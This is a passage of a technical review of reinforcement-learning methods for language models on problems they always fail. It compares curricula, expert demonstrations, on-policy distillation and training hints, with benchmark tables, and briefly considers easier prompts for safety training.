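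The same study also overcame the zero pass rate without using easier puzzles. It first rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, then switched to rewarding only programs that passed them all. The rate of full passes stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Partial credit probably worked here, where VinePPO's had failed, because a wrong program can still pass some tests, whereas VinePPO gives credit only if some attempt eventually succeeds. Partial credit did not help on a harder family of *Manufactoria* puzzles, where full passes stayed at zero.

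### Curricula that models write or schedule

Suitable easy problems often don't exist, so several groups have had models write them. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, collected competition mathematics problems that a three-billion-parameter Llama model had failed 128 times in a row. They made one copy of the model the teacher and another the student. The teacher writes 64 questions with answers, without seeing the hard problems. The student trains on these questions for ten updates, and the teacher's reward is the change in the student's accuracy on a sample of the hard problems. The student then returns to its earlier state, unless recent gains have been large enough to make the improved version the new starting point.

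Sundaram and colleagues tested the trained students on hard problems kept out of training. A student trained only on hard problems solved 9.6% of the test problems from one collection at least once in 32 attempts. Adding the teacher's questions raised this by 9.3 percentage points, while quadrupling the number of answers sampled per hard problem raised it by only 2.8. On a second collection, the teacher's questions added 4.2 points. Ordinary easy problems still helped more than the teacher's questions, which gave about three quarters of the gain from adding 6,750 problems from the first collection's standard training set. The method also takes a lot of compute, since every reward for the teacher requires training several students.

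Only about a third of the teacher's questions came with a fully correct answer, according to a judge model, though 63% made mathematical sense. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a question's structure matters more than the correctness of its answer. Teachers rewarded for writing questions of middling difficulty gave correct answers more often, but their questions were far less varied and helped students less. With one of three such teachers, students made little or no progress. This is a reason for caution about methods like *TTSR* (2026), which rewards a teacher most for variants of failed questions that the student seems to get right half the time, although it also rewards diversity.

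Other methods start from the hard problem itself. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a model writes a simpler theorem related to each unsolved one, and the proof checker Lean grades the attempts. In *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), stronger models break a hard problem into simpler ones, write new variants of the simplest, and recombine these into new problems with the same structure. The trainer keeps those that the target model solves in one to seven of eight attempts.

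They applied this to about 1,250 mathematics problems that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had failed in all eight attempts. After training on the new problems, the model solved 25.0% of the originals at least once in eight attempts. The untrained model solved 9.5% when given eight new attempts, so some of the original failures were bad luck, and the gain from training was about 15 points. Training on variants made by simply asking the stronger models for them gave 23.2%, so the more elaborate construction added little on this measure.

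Lu and colleagues' training improved general performance. Their model averaged 69.8% on eight benchmarks, up from 61.2% before training, while training on existing problems of suitable difficulty raised the average to 67.0%. When they doubled the permitted answer length, their model stayed 1.5 points above the untrained one, but the model trained on existing problems fell below it.

A scheduler, by contrast, arranges problems that already exist. The survey describes E2H, which orders them from easy to hard by success rate. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) picks the questions from which the model can currently learn most efficiently. This method can bring in a hard question once the model can learn from it, but the model still has to reach that point by training on the other questions.

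The order of problems may matter less than one would expect. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write an easy and a medium version of each of 1,012 hard coding problems. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these related problems solved more of the medium and hard training problems than one trained on unrelated problems of the same difficulty, but did only marginally better on separate benchmarks. In further experiments, going from easy to hard gave fast early progress but weaker results on harder problems. Training on medium problems alone worked at least as well as training on easy ones. A model's answers become less varied during training, and Sancaktar and colleagues suspect that starting with easy problems uses up variety the model will need later.

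### When easy problems slow progress on hard ones

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) raise a stronger objection, that training on easy problems can make it harder for a model to learn hard ones. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 mathematics problems that it had failed 128 times in a row, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. They then added easier problems, which the model solved about 30% of the time.

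| Training data | Success rate on the hard problems | Hard problems solved at least once in 16 attempts | Success rate on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.55% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.22% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.24% | 25.1% | 61.9% |

Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a term from earlier work on reinforcement learning. All the problems train the same parameters, and those that already yield rewards dominate the updates. In the simplest case, with a single parameter setting the odds of success on a problem, the gradient from that problem is p(1−p), where p is its success rate. The gradient is 0.21 at a success rate of 30% and about 0.0057 at 0.57%, a 37-fold difference. If updates that help on the easier problem hurt on the harder one, the harder problem's success rate falls and its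 gradient shrinks further.

Dilution is a simpler explanation for the drop in the table and could account for much of it. With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, only about a fifth of the prompts are hard, so a run of the same length includes far fewer attempts at hard problems.

But it can't explain a smaller experiment in which Qu and colleagues trained a model on one hard problem and one easy one. When the easy problem was unrelated, the model learned the hard one much more slowly than when it trained on the hard one alone. A closely related easy problem with a similar success rate slowed learning much less and may even have helped, though the paper is inconsistent on whether it helped. Both easy problems took up the same share of training, so the difference must come from what the model learned on them.

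### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Graph search | *POPE* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
| Hard task | One puzzle type with ten arms of ten nodes | 256 different mathematics problems |
| Easy task | The same puzzle with five arms of five nodes | Other mathematics problems |
| Easy share of the mixture | Half | Half, or about four fifths |
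| Success before training | 0% | 0.57% |
| Success after training on hard problems only | 0% | 13.55% |
| Success after training on the mixture | About 85% | 8.22%, or 2.24% |
| Problems used for the final test | New puzzles | The training problems |

The two studies most likely disagree because their easy problems differed in how closely they resembled the hard ones. A single procedure solves every star graph, so practice on small ones transfers directly to larger ones. Competition problems often need different ideas, so an arbitrary easy problem is unlikely to teach the right one. Results within each study fit this explanation, since some easy puzzles did not help in the first study and the related problem helped more in the second.

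The experiments also differed in whether the model could learn from hard problems alone. In the graph experiment it could not, so adding easy puzzles had no progress to disrupt. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, the hard problems had low but nonzero success rates. A model that solves a problem 0.57% of the time has a 48% chance of failing it 128 times in a row. The occasional successes were enough for the model to learn from, so easy problems competed with training that already worked.

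The final tests differed too. Qu and colleagues tested the model on the same hard problems it had trained on, which favors extra practice on those problems. Adding easy problems improved the model considerably on AIME 2025, which was not in the training data, though AIME is closer in difficulty to the easy set, which weakens this evidence. But Sundaram and colleagues tested on new hard problems and found that adding thousands of ordinary ones helped. Training on hard problems alone had barely worked in their study, as in the graph experiment.

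A trainer can also limit the competition by training on easy problems first and hard ones later. For one of their collections, Sundaram and colleagues trained the student on generated questions for 64 updates and then only on hard problems, and it kept improving after the switch. Sancaktar and colleagues' chains likewise helped most when training moved sharply from one level to the next. Neither study tested ray interference, but both suggest that easy problems are more useful as preparation for hard ones than as a permanent part of the training data.

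Automatic schedulers could try to predict interference between tasks. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to estimate how much practice on one task will help with later ones, but it counts only benefits and leaves harmful effects to future work.

### What an easier alignment prompt would be

A math problem becomes easier with fewer steps or smaller numbers. It is less obvious what makes a harmful request easier to refuse, because a refusal is short and almost any chat model can write one. The answer probably depends on why the model fails.

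If a model helps with a disguised harmful request because it doesn't recognise the harm, the easier versions are less disguised ones. A trainer could start with a plain request, then put it inside a story, then split it across several innocent-looking questions. Like solving the graph puzzle, recognising the harmful request is a skill that can improve with practice.

If the model recognises the harm and helps anyway, it isn't missing a skill that easier prompts could build up. An easier prompt is then just one on which the model sometimes behaves well, perhaps because the harm is more serious or more explicit. For a model that gives in to users' mistaken beliefs, an easier prompt might mention the belief in passing instead of insisting on it. Training on the good answers to these prompts might then also improve the model's behaviour on the prompts it always fails.

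In both cases the easier prompt has to produce mixed answers, which rules out requests so blatant that the model always refuses them. The model could also learn the wrong rule, such as refusing any prompt that contains alarming words, much as the model in the graph experiment learned to look up short paths. It would then still fail on disguised requests and would refuse more harmless ones.

No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by training a model on prompts where it never behaves well, with and without easier versions of them. Curricula do exist in alignment training. Sancaktar and colleagues mention one from 2024 that gradually makes the tasks harder. Sundaram and colleagues describe eva, in which one model rewrites prompts to find ones that another handles badly, which is close to the opposite of finding easier ones. Kumar and colleagues also studied a curriculum for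 safety, using PKU-SafeRLHF, but that dataset's answer pairs are ready-made, so training on them doesn't test whether practice on easier prompts would lead a model to a first safe answer of its own.

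## The case for expert demonstrations and other off-policy data

Exploration and curricula work only if the model eventually produces a good answer by itself. Demonstrations do not require this, because a person or a stronger model writes the good answer, and training then makes that answer more probable. A demonstration might be a full solution to a mathematics problem or a short refusal of a harmful request.

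The size of the update also favours demonstrations. If a prompt has one right answer, which the model gives with probability π, reinforcement learning's average update to that answer's raw score (its logit) is proportional to π(1 − π). Supervised fine-tuning's is proportional to 1 − π, so it is largest for answers the model almost never gives. When π is 0.0001, the first factor is about 0.0001 and the second is almost 1.

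### Three ways to use an expert answer

The standard approach is to fine-tune the model on many demonstrations and then switch to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then starts with a model that already succeeds on many prompts, so more of its groups of answers contain both successes and failures. But the trainer needs demonstrations for a large set of prompts, including many that the model could have learned without them.

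*Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations only where the model fails. Its method, ReLIFT, runs ordinary GRPO and collects the questions the model gets wrong in all eight attempts. It stores each one with a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Once there are enough pairs for a batch, ReLIFT trains the model on them for one supervised step, then resumes GRPO. Supervised steps are therefore frequent early in training and become rarer as the model improves.

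This design came from an experiment that trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model separately with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, then tested both versions on 1,000 validation questions. Supervised fine-tuning did better on questions the original model had failed in all eight attempts, and reinforcement learning did better on the easy and medium ones. Some of those failures must have been bad luck, but both versions were tested on the same questions, so luck doesn't explain the difference. Supervised fine-tuning also made the model fail some questions it used to solve.

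LUFFY, from Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, puts the expert answer inside the group. Each group has seven of the model's own answers and one by DeepSeek-R1, which is always right because the trainers removed the wrong ones beforehand. If the model's seven answers all fail, the rewards are seven zeros and a 1. The mean is 0.125, so the expert answer has an advantage of +0.875 and each failure −0.125. (These are smaller than in standard GRPO because LUFFY doesn't divide by the standard deviation.)

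| Model's own right answers | Mean reward | Advantage of the expert answer | Advantage of a right answer by the model | Advantage of a wrong answer by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 0.125 | +0.875 | none present | −0.125 |
| 3 of 7 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

The expert answer thus matters most when the model fails completely, and its influence fades as the model learns.

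### Why improbable answers are hard to learn from

The advantage says which way to push, but GRPO's update assumes that the model wrote the answers itself. The usual correction for answers from elsewhere is an importance weight, which multiplies each answer's contribution by

w(y) = π(y) / π_expert(y)

These weights can become extremely small or large for long answers because each is a product over all the tokens. If the model gives every token of a 1,000-token solution 0.9 times the probability that the expert does, the weight is 0.9^1000, or about 10^−46, and the solution has almost no effect. If the ratio were 1.1 instead, the weight would be about 10^41 and this one answer would far outweigh all the others. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance*, measured a related effect in a web-search agent. The logarithm of such a weight varied more between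 answers when the agent's prompt included more of a correct list of actions.

Better arithmetic would not solve this, because an exact importance weight reproduces, on average, the update that the model would get from its own answers. On a prompt the model always fails, that update is almost zero. A method that learns anything substantial from the demonstration must therefore depart from the exact correction, and the methods differ in how they do it.

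LUFFY weights each token separately and sets the expert's probability to 1, partly because the expert, DeepSeek-R1, splits text into tokens differently from the model being trained. The weight is then the model's own probability π for the token, and the push on the token's raw score is π(1 − π) times the advantage. This avoids huge weights but gives little push to tokens the model finds unlikely, which may be the ones it most needs to learn. When Yan and colleagues trained a model this way, the training mostly reinforced expert tokens the model already favoured. The model's answers lost variety faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning, and its early lead disappeared.

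Their remedy, policy shaping, replaces the weight π with π/(π + 0.1). The table compares the resulting push on a token's raw score, before multiplying by the advantage, with the push from supervised fine-tuning.

| Model's probability for the expert's token | Without shaping | With shaping | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.990 |
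| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.100 |

Shaping shifts the strongest learning from tokens the model gives a probability of about one half to tokens it gives about one in ten. But it strengthens each token's update at most tenfold, so a token with a probability of one in a million still gets almost no update. Supervised fine-tuning does learn from such tokens, but it trains just as hard on unlikely wording as on unlikely ideas, and Yan and colleagues found that it led to rigid copying and very long answers.

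### Which method works best

Yan and colleagues used their method, LUFFY, to train the seven-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on about 45,000 problems. The model averaged 50.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for reinforcement learning alone and 48.2% for supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues tested their own method, ReLIFT, using nearly the same data but replacing one mathematics benchmark with a general one. ReLIFT scored 52.6%, compared with 50.9% for LUFFY, 50.8% for supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and 46.9% for reinforcement learning alone. ReLIFT needed only about 8,600 demonstrations.

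The results of these comparisons depended on a software error. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, was discarding most of the data in each supervised update. To save memory, trainers split a batch into parts and add up the gradients, but in one common configuration only the first part reached the optimiser. A second, smaller bug gave the wrong weight to answers of different lengths. LUFFY and ReLIFT ran on other software, so the main bug weakened only the methods they were compared with.

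| Method | Yan and colleagues' average | Limozin and colleagues' average |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 44.1% | 52.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 57.0% |
| LUFFY | 50.1% | 46.3% |
| ReLIFT | not tested | 48.8% |

With the bugs fixed, supervised fine-tuning alone beat both newer methods, and the two-stage method scored 3.8 points higher than the best published result for any method that mixes the two kinds of training. Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each, and their LUFFY scores were lower than its developers reported, but the two-stage method also beat the developers' score by a wide margin.

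These are all overall averages, so they don't show what happened to prompts the model initially failed. In the closest test of this, Yan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, which is much weaker at mathematics, on a hard set of problems. Its reward fell to zero with reinforcement learning alone but rose steadily with LUFFY. This is good evidence that an expert answer in the group can restart learning, although the result is for reward during training, not performance on new problems.

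When Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY on the same model, the reward stayed largely flat for 500 steps. After proper supervised fine-tuning, the model began reinforcement learning with a reward of about 60% and ended with an average of 43.7%, compared with 21.5% for the best published mixed method. A model that fails on almost every prompt apparently benefits most from learning the basics from demonstrations before it starts sampling.

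The case for ReLIFT is stronger when demonstrations are scarce. The corrected two-stage method used all of the roughly 46,000 demonstrations, more than five times as many as ReLIFT, and Limozin and colleagues didn't report how it performs with fewer. Ma and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they kept the timing of the supervised steps but used questions the model could sometimes solve. This comparison doesn't depend on the faulty baselines, and it supports using demonstrations for the prompts where all of the model's answers fail.

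But the experts in these studies had limits too. The training set began with 94,000 prompts, and the trainers dropped about half of them because DeepSeek-R1's solution was wrong or too long. Problems that neither the expert nor the model could solve therefore never entered training. For the strongest models, there may be no better model to write the answers. Ma and colleagues say people could write them instead, but they didn't test this.

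### Repairing the model's own answers

An expert's complete solution may look nothing like what the model would write. One way to reduce the mismatch is to keep the good part of a failed answer and have the expert rewrite only the rest. *Recycling Failures* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2026) does this with a process reward model, a network that estimates whether each step of a solution is correct. The paper's method, SCOPE, finds the first step in each failed answer whose estimated chance of being correct is 50% or less. It selects an answer of fairly typical length that went wrong late, and DeepSeek-R1 continues from the last good step. The model then trains on the repaired answer, with the usual GRPO update on its own steps and weighted imitation on the expert's.

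They trained the same Qwen mathematics model on 8,523 problems and averaged its accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 39.2% |
| Process reward model's scores added to the reward | 37.7% |
| Whole answer replaced by the expert's | 43.4% |
| Failed answer repaired by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.6% |
| Failed answer repaired by DeepSeek-R1 | 46.6% |

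Having the weaker expert repair an answer worked better than replacing it with the stronger expert's complete answer. This suggests that closeness to the model's own writing can matter more than the expert's ability. ReLIFT scored 44.8% in the same study.

Ren and colleagues repair an answer whenever at least two in a group are wrong, so the gain doesn't all come from prompts the model always fails. They don't report separate results for groups in which every answer is wrong. The method also helps less when the model's first step is bad, because the expert then writes the entire answer and the mismatch returns.

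In *When All Rollouts Fail*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use their method, PICO, only when all eight of the model's answers to a prompt fail. The model and a teacher then write one more answer together. The teacher's prompt includes an expert solution that the model never sees. For each token, PICO goes down the teacher's 20 most likely choices in order, keeping those that are also among the model's top 50. It stops once the kept tokens hold at least 80% of the model's own probability, then draws one of them at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. If the kept tokens never reach 80%, the model chooses freely.

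Suppose the model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, and the teacher ranks the second word first and the first word second. The teacher's top choice covers only 35% of the model's probability, so the method adds the teacher's second choice, which brings the total to 85%. It then drops the third word and rescales the probabilities of the first two to about 0.59 and 0.41. If the finished answer is correct, it replaces one of the eight failures, which gives the same advantages as in LUFFY's group of seven failures and one success.

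In mathematics training, this rescued about 80% of the all-wrong questions for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76% for an eight-billion-parameter one. It rescued 36% on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. Luck can't account for most of this, since even a model with a 20% success rate on these questions would rescue only a fifth of them with an ordinary ninth answer. The share of groups with a training signal rose from 57% with GRPO to 92%, but each step took 44 minutes instead of 28.

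During training, the number of questions for which the model produced no right answer also stayed lower with PICO than with GRPO or LUFFY. This is the study's most direct evidence that PICO reduces uniform failure, though it comes from training questions. PICO's results on separate tests were good too.

| Method | Average on six benchmarks, 4B model | Average on six benchmarks, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
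| GRPO | 27.9% | 31.8% |
| ReLIFT | 23.2% | 31.7% |
| LUFFY | 29.8% | 33.6% |
| PICO | 32.0% | 35.4% |

When the teacher alone wrote the extra answer, the smaller model's average on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 37.2% to 33.8%, close to GRPO's 32.7%. So most of the improvement seems to depend on the answer being one the model could plausibly have written. But Wang and colleagues didn't compare PICO with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, the method that did best once its bugs were fixed.

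PICO's importance weights are well behaved for individual tokens, starting between 0.8 and 1, but small shifts accumulate over an answer. Late in training, the average shift was about 0.06 per token in log-probability, or 60 over 1,000 tokens. This makes a typical joint answer of that length about 10^26 times likelier under joint writing than under the model alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their weights correct the choice of each token but not the chance of reaching that point in the answer. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lets an earlier trained model replace a few tokens in one answer out of 16. It avoids token-level weights because changing one token affects everything after it.

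The 80% rule also limits what PICO can repair. Any token the model gives more than a 20% chance remains available, because excluding it would leave less than 80% of the probability. The method can steer a model away from many unlikely mistakes, but not from one it is very likely to make. A model that begins to comply with a harmful request 99% of the time would still do so at least that often.

### On-policy distillation

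A teacher can also help without writing any part of the answer. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained, called the student, writes its own answer and a stronger model scores every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a simple version in which the advantage of a token is

A = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

If the student gave a token a 60% chance and the teacher would have given it 1%, the advantage is about −4.1. If the teacher would have given it 90%, the advantage is about +0.4. The method scores each token without comparing answers or using a final grade, so eight wrong answers still produce thousands of different scores.

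One example is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because the ice melts. The student treated it as ordinary arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the earlier words.

On-policy distillation can be very efficient. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from Qwen3's developers, whose eight-billion-parameter model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after supervised training. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800. In its own experiment, the company fine-tuned a model of the same size on 400,000 demonstrations, then raised its score from 60% to 70% with about 150 steps of distillation. These are again overall scores, for students that could already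 solve more than half of the problems.

### Where a teacher's scores stop helping

The supervised training beforehand was important. The student gets scores only for tokens it samples, so the method has little effect on a token the student never chooses. Averaged over everything the student might sample, the push on a token's raw score is

p · (D − log(p/q))

where p and q are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the token and D is the average of log(p/q) over the student's choices. The push is proportional to p, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, and the student gives the right one a probability of 0.0001 while the teacher gives it 0.99. The push towards it is about 0.0014, compared with almost 1 for supervised fine-tuning. On-policy distillation therefore works well when the student is undecided and poorly when it is confidently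 wrong. This may be one reason for the runs that *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes, in which the student stops approaching the teacher while the two still differ substantially.

An experiment in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) shows when this matters. If the teacher penalized an ordinary word, the student switched to words that the teacher didn't penalize. The harm came when the teacher strongly favored a token that the answer needed but the student couldn't produce, such as the marker that ends the answer. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found a similar problem in small student models. They rarely reached a finished solution, where the teacher would have stopped, so they got little practice in stopping.

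The scores can also mislead after a mistake, because the teacher scores each token given everything the student has already written. If the student has started repeating itself, the teacher may assign high probability to more repetition. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) found that the two models then agree almost perfectly, leaving almost no training signal even though the answer is useless. A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily help. According to *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the benefit depends on whether the teacher's scores separate the student's right answers from its wrong ones. This can't be checked on a prompt the student always fails, because the student has no right answers to compare.

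Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tested on-policy distillation on difficult problems. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student with a four-billion-parameter teacher on 904 mathematics problems that the student didn't reliably solve. They tried several ways of changing the student, from full fine-tuning to small adjustments of its internal activity. Its accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even as its token probabilities moved closer to the teacher's during training. They tested most of these configurations on AIME 2024. They think the teacher was mostly continuing the student's errors instead of correcting them. Training a smaller student with the same software raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 43.6% to 48.2%.

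The direction of the result is more convincing than its size, because three runs of one configuration changed the AIME 2024 score by −6.7, −20 and 0 points. The successful comparison also used a different student, teacher and benchmark. That student got more than half of the test problems wrong, so frequent failure alone doesn't seem to prevent distillation from working.

The 904 problems weren't all uniform failures either, since the student could solve some of them up to three times in four. In a separate sample, Yang and colleagues found 57 problems that the student never solved. When they gave it the full worked solution to each, it got only 17.5% of them right. They take this improvement from zero as a sign that the student has the capacity to solve such problems and lacks only the information. But where the student fails even with the solution, the cause may be a faulty answer key or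 a formatting problem, which a better teacher wouldn't fix.

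## The case for hints during training

A hint is a compromise between leaving the model to explore and giving it a complete demonstration. The trainer adds partial help to the prompt, such as the opening of a solution, and the model writes the answer itself. If some hinted answers succeed and others fail, the model can learn through GRPO from a problem it always fails without help. The answers are also in the model's own wording, which avoids much of the mismatch that makes an expert's text hard to learn from. But the model won't have hints when people use it, so training has to teach it to succeed without them.

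### Starting from the opening of a human solution

Qu and colleagues developed Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE) for their 256 hard mathematics problems. They had already tried an entropy bonus, looser limits on large updates, and rewards for solving a problem at least once in several attempts. None of these made more of the problems solvable.

POPE needs a written solution to each problem. Before training, the model attempts the problem with openings of that solution of several lengths, and the trainer keeps the shortest one that leads to a right answer. If none does, the trainer picks a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. The hinted prompt contains the problem, the opening, and an instruction to study the partial solution and continue it. Training then mixes the hard problems with their hinted versions in equal numbers. Each problem's opening stays the same throughout,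 and the updates apply only to what the model writes after it.

Training with hints can help a model solve the same problem without them. Suppose a solution needs an unusual idea, which the model has 1% of the time, and then a calculation, which it gets right 5% of the time. Its success rate is 0.05%, and only about one in 250 groups of eight answers contains a success. If the hint supplies the idea, the model can practise the calculation. Once it gets the calculation right 80% of the time, its unhinted success rate is 0.8%. About one group in 16 then contains a success, so GRPO can reinforce the idea too.

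Qu and colleagues give a similar explanation and add that reasoning models often go back over earlier steps. A hinted answer may therefore restate the opening it was given in the model's own words, which brings it closer to something the model could write unaided. To test this, they told the model not to repeat, paraphrase or mention the hint. It then solved more of the hinted problems but fewer of the unhinted ones. This is good evidence that restating the hint matters, although the new instruction may also have changed the answers in other ways.

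The table shows how models trained with and without the hinted versions perform when tested without hints. The hard problems were used in training, while HMMT 2025 is a separate competition.

| Training problems | Hinted versions added | Success rate on hard problems | Hard problems solved at least once in 16 attempts | Success rate on HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | No | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
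| 256 hard | Yes | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | No | 8.2% | 23.8% | 37.2% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | Yes | 14.3% | 38.9% | 38.1% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | No | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | Yes | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

In the first pair of rows, hints raised the number of hard problems solved at least once from about 84 to 109. The average success rate rose much less, which implies that many of the newly solved problems still had low success rates. Hints made the most difference when the data included many easy problems. Without hints, these slowed progress on the hard ones.

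The same human solutions were poor training targets. After supervised fine-tuning on them, the model solved the hard problems only 2.0% of the time, and adding reinforcement learning afterward gave almost no advantage over reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning worked much better in Limozin and colleagues' study, but their demonstrations came from a reasoning model that writes long chains of thought. Human solutions are usually shorter and leave out false starts, so they may work better as hints.

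### Hints only after progress stalls

POPE gives a hint for every hard problem from the start. *Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) withholds hints for the first 15% of training to see which problems the model can learn without them. Many early failures come from things like an unfamiliar answer format, and they disappear with ordinary training.

After that, when all eight answers in a group are wrong, the trainer looks for the least help that lets the model succeed. The model first gets a hint about the relevant concept or formula, then a plan, then concrete steps of the calculation. Each kind of hint has four parts, which the trainer reveals one at a time, so the model may make up to 12 more attempts. The first right answer replaces a random wrong one in the group. The group then has one success and seven failures, which gives the same advantages as a single unaided success in ordinary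 GRPO. If all 12 attempts fail, the problem still contributes nothing to training.

Some of these successes would occur even if the hints were useless. A model with a 1% success rate has an 11% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. Comparing the method with 12 extra unhinted attempts would show how much the hints contribute.

A seven-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model averaged 50.9% on seven benchmarks when trained with the method, compared with 45.2% for GRPO and 46.6% for LUFFY, which used the same training data. About three quarters of the gain over GRPO came from three competition sets of 30 or 40 problems each, and the researchers reported the best checkpoint of each run, so the true advantage may well be smaller.

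Zhang and colleagues counted "graduations" during the first 300 training steps to see whether the model still needed its hints. With Scaf-GRPO, a problem graduated when the model went from solving it with a hint to solving it without one. With GRPO, it graduated when the model went from complete failure to a success.

| Model | Graduations with GRPO | Graduations with Scaf-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1,123 | 2,670 |
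| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 434 | 483 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 464 | 723 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 453 | 694 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 577 | 986 |

These are unaided successes on problems the model had failed, so they are more relevant here than benchmark averages. But a problem seems to count even if the model later fails it again, so one lucky answer may be enough. The gain was also only 11% for the seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, which improved most on the benchmarks.

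Training with hints still required easier problems. The model had failed about half of the training problems in all eight initial attempts and sometimes solved the rest. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the failed problems alone, the average fell to 45.2%, the same as for GRPO on the mixed set.

### Which prompt the update should use

Both methods sample some answers from prompts that include a hint, then make those answers more likely given those prompts. This update doesn't train the model directly on the prompts without hints, so any improvement there depends on both versions leading to similar reasoning.

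*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how training with hints can fail. A model can choose between a shortcut, which always works with the hint and never without it, and a sound method, which works 30% of the time either way. Training with the hint favours the shortcut, even though it will be useless once the hint is removed. Even a one-to-one mixture of hinted and unhinted prompts would favour the shortcut, since its average success rate is 50%. A real model could do better by learning to use the shortcut only when it sees a hint, but then the hinted practice would have taught it nothing useful.

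GRPO's update uses a ratio for each token, with the token's current probability on top and its probability at the time of sampling underneath. A trainer can include the hint in both, in neither, or only underneath. Guide-GRPO, by Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, and Off-Context GRPO both include it only underneath:

w_t = π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, h, y_<t)

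Here x is the problem, h is the hint, y_t is the token, y_<t is the answer so far, and π_old is the model that sampled the answer. If a token had a probability of 0.5 with the hint but has 0.05 without it, its ratio is 0.1 and it has little effect on the update. If the hint didn't change the token's probability, the ratio starts at 1.

| Hint in the current probability | Hint in the sampling probability | Methods |
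|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | POPE, Scaf-GRPO |
| No | No | Unstable in tests by Nath and colleagues and by Agrawal and colleagues |
| No | Yes | Guide-GRPO, Off-Context GRPO |

### What the correction does to rare successes

The corrected ratio aims at the right objective, but it works poorly on prompts the model always fails. Let p be the success rate without the hint and q the rate with it. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the ratio, applied to complete answers, multiplies the credit for successes by p/q on average and the penalty for failures by (1−p)/(1−q). If p is 0.001 and q is 0.5, successes keep only 0.2% of their credit, while the penalty for failures almost doubles.

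Agrawal and colleagues see this as an advantage because the model gets little credit for copying a hint. They also say that failures can still drive learning when p is close to zero. But they prove that the exact correction leaves the expected update the same as for the model's own unhinted answers. As with expert answers, that update vanishes as p approaches zero. The hint can reduce noise in the estimate, but it can't increase the expected update.

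Nath and colleagues find a similar limit. According to their theorem, the extra improvement from hints on a problem is proportional to p(1−p)^k, where k is the number of unhinted answers, multiplied by the average advantage of the hinted answers. When k is 8 and that advantage is held constant, the benefit is greatest at a p of about 11%. It is about 44 times smaller when p is 0.1%, and zero when p is zero.

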